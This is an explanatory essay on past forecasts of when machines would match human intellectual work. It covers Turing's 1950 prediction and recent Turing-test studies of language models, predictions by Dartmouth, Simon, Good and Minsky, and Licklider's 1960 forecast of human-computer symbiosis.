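# Forecasts of when machines will match human intellectual work, and the long period of human-computer collaboration

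## What a forecast of machine intelligence claims and how it is scored

Forecasts of machine intelligence are statements about when computers will do the intellectual work that people do. They are nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted one version of this for about the year 2000, and some of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) soon predicted greater achievements at earlier dates. In 1960, the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider made a different kind of forecast, predicting a long interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. Many of the early dates passed without the predicted machines, but the size of the errors is hard to judge because forecasters had quite different achievements in mind and often did not say what would count as success.

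### Targets that forecasts confuse

Conversation is the easiest achievement to test. A person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and then says whether it was a human or a machine. Other forecasts concern one hard task, often chess. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed histories of the field for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, quotes an account in which early AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. A forecast for chess can be treated as roughly a forecast for all human intellectual work only if that belief is correct.

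Human-level machine intelligence is a much larger claim, because it means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but gave no date. Nobody can test the full range at once, so some researchers prefer a measure that increases gradually. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

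A forecast can also include cost as a condition. A machine that audits a company's books as well as an accountant but costs ten times as much would not threaten accountants' jobs. In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Even then, employers may go on employing people. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers often quote that sentence alone, but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines gained least on them, such as face-to-face service and manual work in rough surroundings. The test of Simon's sentence is therefore what machines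 could do in 1980, not how many people had jobs.

### Automation and augmentation

A capable machine can work with people as well as replace them. Around 1960 this collaboration still had to be forecast, because people normally used computers through batch processing. A user prepared a job, typically on punched cards, handed it over and collected the printed result hours or days later. A single typing error could waste the whole wait, and the delay kept people from working through a problem with the computer. In interactive computing, the person gets a result at once and can respond to it. But computers were too expensive to sit idle while one user thought. Time-sharing solved this by switching one machine among many users so quickly that each could work with it interactively.

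Automation replaces the person with a computer, while augmentation uses the computer to make the person better at the work. One measure of augmentation is uplift, the number of times faster people work with AI than without it. Licklider used the term "man-computer symbiosis" for the closest form of augmentation, in which a person and a computer think and decide together in real time. Augmentation can also replace people, since a program that doubles one accountant's speed may put a second accountant out of work. The forecasts still differ in what would prove them wrong. A forecast of full automation fails if the work still needs people when the date arrives. A forecast of a long partnership fails if computers turn out to be little help in thinking, or if they can soon do the work without people.

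### The four parts of a scoreable forecast

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, a date, a probability and the conditions under which the forecast holds. The British mathematician I.J. Good came closer than most to supplying all four. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that such a brain would arrive within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He gave no probability for the range itself, so nobody can tell whether he thought it had a 50 per cent chance of being right or a 90 per cent one. The outcome is the weakest part of the forecast, because people could argue about whether almost any computer is "really useful".

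Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, propose reducing every prediction to something observers could check before anyone scores it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no reduction, because it gives a date and at least names a test. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, and a scorer must work out from the text what would count as one. Conditional predictions are difficult for a different reason. One example is the claim that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. It has no date, and no one can test it until somebody builds such an AI.

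The lead time of a forecast is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. Turing's lead time was 50 years, and the lead time to the middle of Good's range was 20. A median forecast is either the date by which one forecaster gives an even chance, or the middle answer of a group. The two are easy to confuse, and a group's middle answer can hide enormous disagreement. The Delphi method is meant to reduce such disagreement through several rounds of questions, in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Collections of old forecasts also suffer from selection bias, because bold statements get published and quoted, while a researcher who thought the matter hopelessly uncertain may have published nothing.

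When a forecast gives an event a probability below 1, a missed date does not refute it but does count as evidence against it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of some machine by 1980, a rival gives 10 per cent, and 1980 comes without the machine. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.4 and the rival gave it 0.9, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by 9 to 4. Another common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The first forecaster scores 0.36 and the rival 0.01, where lower is better. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a poor forecaster can beat a careful one by luck.

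Many misses are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one miss, but weaker than their number suggests. If ten forecasters each gave machines an even chance of matching human intellectual work by 1980, and their errors were independent, the chance of ten misses would be 1 in 1,024. But their errors would surely not be independent, because AI researchers of one generation read the same papers and shared the same hopes. One mistaken assumption could make all ten forecasts wrong. When a forecaster gave no probability, the scorer can only count the years between the predicted date and the event.

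### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and must work out which is which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, while the human tries to help. Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits.

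The 70 per cent is part of the outcome Turing forecast. It is the interrogator's success rate, not Turing's confidence in his forecast. The machine therefore has to mislead the interrogator in at least three games out of ten, while blind guessing would make the interrogator wrong in five. Of the four parts of a forecast, Turing supplied a sharp outcome, an approximate date and a condition about storage, but no probability.

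Turing's reasons were partly arithmetical. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he supposed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. Engineers could already provide 10⁷, and he thought existing machines were probably fast enough, so the remaining problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce some 10⁹ digits (60 × 50 × roughly 330 days × 1,000), if they discarded nothing. He doesn't say whether he based his fifty-year forecast on this calculation or only found that the two agreed. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

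In the same paragraph, Turing also forecast that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Only something like an opinion poll could test that forecast, and he had opened the paper by calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by a poll.

No program came close to meeting the forecast by the end of the century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, by Graham Oppy and David Dowe, reports that simple lines of questioning exposed every entrant in the preceding decade of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. Success was still announced for PC Therapist, which fooled half its judges in 1991, and for Eugene Goostman, which fooled a third in 2014. A third is nominally enough, since it means judges were right less than 70 per cent of the time. Oppy and Dowe reject both results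 because the trials were very small and gave no good basis for a claim about an average interrogator.

Large trials became possible only with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Cameron Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test of OpenAI's model GPT-4. With the best set of instructions, players took it for a human in 49.7 per cent of games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment that randomly assigned 500 paid participants to be human witnesses or to question one partner for five minutes. The partner was a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games and real people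 human in 67 per cent.

This two-player version departs from Turing's game, in which the interrogator can compare a machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the third player in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and had released their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes on a split screen. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 played either with only basic instructions or with the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later run with 205 people, games lasted fifteen minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

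Turing's threshold is a rate of correct identifications, so the figures below are 100 per cent minus the share of games in which interrogators mistook the machine for the human.

| Study | Machine | Right identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, two players, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 46% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| | ELIZA | 78% |
| Jones and Bergen, three players, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
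| | Llama 3.1 with persona | 44% |
| | Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 62% |
| | GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 64% |
| | ELIZA | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen, three players, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| | Llama 3.1 with persona | 44% |
| | ELIZA | 83% |

GPT-4 comfortably met the threshold in 2024. Its margin of error ran from 37 to 56 per cent, and interrogators were still right only about 57 per cent of the time when games with human witnesses are included in the average. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human far more often than they picked the actual human, a result Turing had not asked for.

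Turing's fifty-year forecast period ended in 2000. The public test came in 2023, the controlled two-player test in 2024 and the first three-player results in 2025, so the true lead time was about 75 years rather than 50. These are the dates of tests, and a good enough program may have existed a little earlier. Turing's forecast was less accurate on storage. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and storing even one binary digit for each would take about four hundred times the capacity he gave. If that capacity is read as a strict condition of the forecast, no one has yet shown a machine that fulfils it.

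The results show that the machines can pass for a human stranger in a short typed conversation. Keeping interrogators to 70 per cent accuracy or less is weak evidence of anything more, because the bar is low. Among the online workers in the three-player experiment, interrogators were right 73 per cent of the time about ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, which put it within three points of Turing's mark. Jones and Bergen call the 70 per cent figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50 per cent, the level at which interrogators do no better than guessing. By that standard, the models with personas passed and ELIZA failed. With basic instructions, the language models fell short among the students, while among the online workers the interrogators' accuracy did not differ reliably from chance.

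Even scholars confuse the test with the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala correctly give Turing's prediction as a 30 per cent pass rate in one place, but in another they list it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", a larger claim than he made.

The conversations give more reason for caution. Only 12 per cent of the three-player games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, while 61 per cent included small talk. Interrogators did well when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something, so a machine has to hide what it knows. Benjamin Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and he notes that the models could act a part but seemed less able to work out which part to act. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that an earlier experiment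 of this type proved only that developers can tune an AI to pass a very simple version of the test, on which people also do poorly. The persona results partly support this, but in the three-player game a machine has to seem more human than a real person, over fifteen minutes as well as five, and slang alone is unlikely to achieve that. None of these results shows that a machine can do the rest of the intellectual work people do.

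Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass his test without restrictions, according to Diane Proudfoot in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If five minutes with ordinary interrogators counts as unrestricted, machines passed in 2025, at least 27 years earlier than he forecast in 1952 and 25 years later than he forecast in 1950. If it does not count, the 1952 forecast remains open until at least 2052.

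## Predictions by the founders of artificial intelligence, 1955 to 1970

Few early AI researchers published a date for human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of the field's early publications contained no view on how soon it would arrive. The well-known forecasts come from a handful of people, mainly Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky, so they are likely to be a biased sample of the field's views. Later writers have sometimes quoted these forecasts out of context or with the wrong date.

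### The Dartmouth proposal of 1955

Historians of AI credit a summer study at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested ten people for two months in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy was a mathematician at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky was a researcher at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester, a computer designer at IBM, and Claude Shannon, who had developed the statistical theory of information.

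"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It gave no date for this, but it made a much smaller prediction about the summer of 1956, which was about a year away. It predicted that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" that summer on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, to form abstractions and concepts, to solve problems then reserved for humans, and to improve themselves.

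McCarthy and colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. This was their main reason for thinking one summer's work could bring progress, because a few clever people could hope to make up for a shortage of ideas in that time, but not for a shortage of hardware.

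Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that the forecast would have looked very reliable at the time. The four men had long experience of turning complex problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, so it was natural to suppose, wrongly, that ordinary language would be no harder. Many things that people find difficult, such as long calculations, are easy for computers, but things that people do without effort, such as seeing and moving about, are very hard for them. Researchers later named this Moravec's paradox, but in 1955 nobody had much evidence for it.

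Armstrong and colleagues argue that a contemporary could still have objected. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Turing had estimated in 1950 that about 13,600 times as much storage would be needed.

Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong, and wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks. That is harsh on the proposal, because McCarthy and his co-authors promised only an advance on one or more of the four problems. A program that proved theorems in logic was arguably such an advance, although Newell had begun the work behind it in the autumn of 1955, before the workshop met. Muehlhauser quotes a report that McCarthy, speaking at a conference in 2006, said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the group had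 thought. This is better evidence of failure, since McCarthy had evidently hoped for more than he put in writing.

### What the first programs did

Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote the theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist. A computer can in principle find a proof by trying every sequence of permitted steps, but the number of sequences multiplies with each step. With ten choices at each step, an eight-step proof is one of 100 million possible sequences. Newell preferred heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but can fail. Laird and Rosenbloom recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992) that, as a student, Newell had taken every class taught by the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* teaches this kind of reasoning.

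According to LispCast's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Logic Theorist compared the current state of a problem with the goal, then applied one of a small set of operations to reduce the difference. A student can solve 2x + 3 = 11 the same way. The goal is to have x alone on the left, so the student subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the added 3, which gives 2x = 8. The student then divides both sides by 2 to remove the factor of 2, which gives x = 4. Choosing each operation to reduce a difference avoids useless ones, such as squaring both sides.

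The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a work on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one proof was more elegant than theirs, and the program's creators tried to publish a short article listing it as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently declined the article. In 1957 they extended the method in the General Problem Solver, which was meant to work on any problem expressed as a starting point, a goal and a set of operations. It set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to the National Academies Press's *Allen Newell*.

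Other programs played draughts or proved theorems in geometry. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) admired a program's proof that a triangle with two equal sides, OA and OB, has two equal angles. Textbooks usually draw an extra line to prove this, but the program compared triangle AOB with its mirror image, BOA. Since OA equals OB and OB equals OA, the two triangles match, so the angles at A and B are equal. Good thought some of the machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have found.

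Researchers understandably took these programs for a first step, because proving theorems was work for highly educated people and the Logic Theorist did it by a method that owed little to the subject matter. If the method was general, researchers could reach general intelligence by giving it more operations and more knowledge. But people had already done much of the thinking. In the algebra example, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a difference and which operations reduce it, and few everyday problems are already set out this way. Newell seems to have recognised the difficulty. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describes how, after the first programs, he increasingly worked on the limitations and inflexibilities that stopped anyone from extending the programs into a general theory of the mind.

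### Chess as the supposed core of thought

The first AI researchers believed that great chess playing held the core of human thought because they were convinced that certain underlying principles govern all intelligent behaviour. They reasoned that chess takes intelligence, so it must involve these principles, and that researchers could isolate the principles there as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks. Muehlhauser quotes this argument from a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Chess also has exact rules and a clear result, which makes progress easy to measure.

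Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention the obvious objection that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. They set it aside as hindsight, but this seems too generous, because anyone in 1957 could have known such people. Another gap in the argument is that, even if common principles do govern human intelligence, a machine might win at chess without using them.

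Newell, Shaw and Simon took the argument seriously when they designed their own chess program to examine only a few promising moves, as a person does. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts this with stronger programs of later decades, which used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. A victory by one of these later programs could fulfil a forecast about chess while showing almost nothing about other kinds of thinking.

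Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the more modest case that chess programs shed light on artificial intelligence and were not too difficult to write. He worried that a machine might sometimes beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". To make memorised openings useless, he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. He also noticed that much of what looks like imagination to an amateur is routine to a master. A machine with only the master's routine might therefore seem imaginative, even to its programmer.

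### The ten-year predictions of 1957

Simon announced the chess forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They described the content as joint work, though writers often credit the predictions to Simon alone.

In a November 1957 talk, printed in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". This wording comes from AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of AI predictions. The condition is sensible because a chess federation could have excluded machines. The ten years ended in November 1967 counting from the talk, or in 1968 counting from the printed version, as AGIRecord does. According to AGIRecord, the strongest programs in 1968 were still well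 below master level. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 40 years after the talk.

The early RAND Corporation chess program seems to have been one basis for the forecast. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the recollection of a man who had read about that program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He misremembers the date of the speech as 1956, a year too early, but his reaction suggests that expertise in chess was a better guide here than expertise in computing.

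Another prediction for the same ten years was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is much harder to score because it is unclear which critics, or how many, would have to accept the music. One friendly critic would be enough on a loose reading, while a strict reading would require something like a consensus.

Simon also forecast human-level machine intelligence in the talk. He said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser takes him to have meant the next few decades, which is reasonable given the ten-year predictions in the same talk. But Simon gave no date, so nobody can say in which year this forecast failed, and the ten-year deadline of the chess forecast does not apply to it.

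### How Good's date moved

Good made four forecasts in eleven years, so he is the best example for studying how an early forecaster changed his mind. He gave the first in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. His estimate for a really useful artificial brain was 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives an uneven range of about 13 to 30 years.

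He thought the number of nerve cells in the human cortex, about five billion, counted against an early date. In favor of one, he expected electronic parts to be more reliable than nerve cells and perhaps a million times as fast within ten years. He also thought engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful, though he admitted that evolution had had a very long time and a wide area to work in. None of these considerations implies a figure of 20 years, which he called a guess.

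In 1962 Good gave a single year, 1978, and a cost of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion (10 to the power 8.7 dollars, give or take 1.0 in the exponent). He argued that because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and human forms evolved only in the last million, the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

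Good's lizard argument is stronger than his predicted date. He pointed out that a lizard cannot play draughts, which computers already could, yet he treated matching the lizard as the hard part. This comes close to Moravec's paradox, which the Dartmouth group had missed. But how long evolution took over each stage is weak evidence of how long engineers will need, and Good gave no reason to think that anyone could build a machine to match a lizard by the 1970s.

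He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Machines might be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a little intelligence and an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, though without much inspiration by the standards of gifted people. For the rest of the twentieth century, this second forecast was more accurate than his main one, at least about finding information.

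Good's 1965 paper has the most demanding target, an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Until then, he wrote, people and machines working very closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats.

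In this paper, Good seems to have already moved his estimate past 1978. He expected that by about 1980 the achievements of people working with machines would encourage large grants for further development, which would make little sense if he still expected the machine to be finished in 1978. He completed the first draft in April 1963, soon after his 1978 guess appeared in print.

Good made his last forecast of the period in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He expected the ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser quotes the forecast date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

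| Published | Target | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine able to design its successor | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 (14 to 34) |

His forecast in the lecture of December 1958, twenty years ahead, pointed to the end of 1978, and his guess of 1962 was practically the same. Over the next eight years his predicted date moved sixteen years later, or two years for every year that passed. His uncertainty hardly changed. The far end of his range was 2.25 times as distant as the near end in 1959 (1.5 × 1.5) and 2.4 times as distant in 1970 (34 ÷ 14).

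Good may have moved the date partly because he had changed the target from a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine, which is a greater achievement. But he expected one to follow soon after the other. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size for an explosion, and in the 1965 paper he thought that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost. To his credit, he revised the date in 1970, two years before the earliest date in his first range. The revision was still too small, since nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2004.

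Good predicted the machine's design more accurately than its date. In the 1965 paper he expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language very well. Today's large language models fit that description, but they don't use the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons.

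### Simon's twenty years

In 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do", which set a deadline of 1980. Writers sometimes date the prediction to 1965, which would move the deadline to 1985. The surrounding sentences matter more, because Simon used comparative advantage there to forecast which occupations people would have.

Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. In the time each takes to make a repair, the machine could write ten reports and the person only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to give the person the repairs, even though the machine is ten times faster at them.

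Simon called his conclusions armchair analysis. Besides face-to-face services and rough manual work, he expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment and doing some kinds of problem-solving that nobody had written a program for. He thought people would spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser, who quotes the passage, doubts that Simon had anything like human-level machine intelligence in mind, given the advantages he left to people. The doubt is fair for unprogrammed problem-solving, since a machine that could do any work should be able to do that too. But an appeal to comparative advantage doesn't show which level of machine intelligence Simon meant, because the principle holds whether or not machines are better at everything. Simon also repeated the technical claim in the same passage, without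 qualification. The fairest reading is that he made a very bold forecast about what machines could do and a cautious one about jobs.

The bold forecast failed. Daniel Crevier wrote, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, that intelligent machines seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than they had ten years earlier. Simon's forecast about jobs is harder to test, because he made it for an economy that already had the machines.

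### Minsky's forecasts and the *Life* article

Minsky wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died 55 years later, in 2016, and no such machine had appeared by then. The word "may" makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, since he could have meant a probability of 10 per cent or of 90.

In a panel discussion the same year, he thought it possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. According to Muehlhauser, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Like the Dartmouth proposal, the remark shows how readily researchers of the time could believe that they had nearly enough computing power and lacked only the programs.

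By 1967 Minsky no longer hedged. He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He based this on the programs of the previous decade, which played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast failed, because far more than a "few compartments" of intellect were still beyond machines in the 1990s.

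In November 1970, *Life* magazine published a much more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky. In an article about the Stanford robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful, and that a common estimate among them was 15 years.

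Several histories that Muehlhauser draws on report that Minsky disowned the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated it to him because they were changing computers at the time.

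The article is poor evidence of the exact words of a conversation, because its verifiable errors show that Darrach was careless or made things up. He misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier reports that it could barely get along a straight corridor.

Some evidence supports Darrach's account. Minsky had already published very optimistic forecasts, and leading researchers considered short timelines possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The remarks of the researchers who asked for 15 years are weaker support because they also come from Darrach.

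Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is less convincing than his denial. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest endorsement of that view by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977. The view is also hard to reconcile with Minsky's conviction in 1967 that a generation would be enough. He may have misremembered his later caution as something he already felt in 1970. His rebuttal might settle what he thought at the time, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

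On balance, the quotation should not count as a forecast by Minsky. He denied it immediately, a colleague independently accused the article of inventing quotations, and the article's other errors make the accusation believable. Minsky's 1967 sentence is a much better record of his optimism, and its deadline was about twenty years later than the one in *Life*.

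## Licklider's 1960 forecast of a long period of human-computer collaboration

The early programs that impressed Simon, Newell and Minsky also impressed Licklider. He was an experimental psychologist who in the early 1950s advised the Lincoln Laboratory, a centre for air-defence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, he saw there how a person could work directly with a computer through a display screen, a keyboard and a light pen, which most computer users of the time had never done. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) conceded that machines would one day do most thinking by themselves, but he was more interested in the years before that.

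### The concession and the claim

Licklider conceded to AI enthusiasts, among whom he counted himself, that machines alone would dominate thinking "in the distant future". He had some evidence for this, since a plane geometry program was already proving theorems at about the speed of Brooklyn high-school students and making similar mistakes. He thought the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions on such programs. But he conceded the point mainly to avoid an argument, because his proposal did not require machines to stay inferior for ever.

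Licklider claimed that a "fairly long interim" would come first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. Good suggested the same five years later, but qualified it with "perhaps".

Biologists use "symbiosis" for a close union of two unlike organisms. Licklider's example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and whose figs feed the insect's larvae. He contrasted symbiosis between people and computers with two other ways of combining people and machines. In older systems, the machine merely extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. In some newer ones, the machine did most of the work, and people did whatever engineers had failed to automate. SAGE, the American air defence computer network, was largely of this newer kind, since its designers wanted automation but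 still needed operators to help the computer.

These exclusions narrow the forecast considerably. People who only catch the errors of an otherwise automatic system are not partners in Licklider's sense, however many there are, and neither is a physicist who submits one calculation and waits a day for the answer.

Licklider gave no probability, but he wrote that the interim "will" happen, which suggests confidence. He did not say how to decide which intellectual advances are the main ones, but the forecast would clearly have failed if people had kept making nearly all of them without computers, or if machines had begun making them alone before any partnership existed. Whether the interim has ended depends on what AI systems did in the 2020s.

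### Where the date of 1980 came from

The only date Licklider's paper gives for the end of the interim is 1980, which came from a "multidisciplinary study group" that had examined the Air Force's future research problems. The group estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance" until then. Of the twenty years remaining, Licklider allowed "say, five years" to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. But he wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", so the interim could end at any time from 1975 to 2465. He expected those years, however many there were, to be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

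The year 1980 was also when Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do, but the study group was predicting a much smaller achievement. A machine could do much of the thinking involved in planning air raids, for example, and still be useless at medicine or law. Human-level machine intelligence would presumably take longer. Licklider conceded that machines would dominate thinking in general, but he ended the interim at the study group's date for military thinking, so if anything he made it too short.

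Licklider did not name the study group, but it was most probably the one that the National Academy of Sciences assembled for the Air Force at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summers of 1957 and 1958. According to *Harnessing the Genie*, by the Air Force historian Michael Gorn (1988), more than 300 participants and consultants contributed to the study, and its final report was to cover the years 1958 to 1978. In November 1958 Licklider gave an oral report titled "Man-Computer Symbiosis" on behalf of the study's Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* quotes a passage from this report that matches the 1960 sentence about machines and military thinking almost word for word.

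This is good evidence but not proof. Gorn lists a panel on psychological and social sciences, but none with the name of Licklider's committee, and Licklider could have been citing some other Air Force group.

If the identification is right, Licklider had been the spokesman for the group whose estimate he later cited, so that estimate isn't independent support for his own view. His oral report put the wait at 10 to 20 years, or 1968 to 1978. The paper's date of 1980 is slightly later than the end of that range, which he had presented less than two years before. The group probably didn't study the question for long. Gorn reports that contributors stayed at Woods Hole for only a few days at a time, and that the military uses of space became the main subject after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957.

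The yardstick was probably military because the Air Force had largely funded the background work for the paper, as Licklider acknowledged in a note on its first page.

### Why the case hardly depends on the date

Licklider wanted researchers to start work on interactive computing at once. If it takes L years for machines to think so well alone that nobody gains from working with them, and B years to build a human-computer partnership, people will have L − B years to use it. The effort of building it is wasted if L is less than B, but if L is greater, its exact value affects only how long the benefits last.

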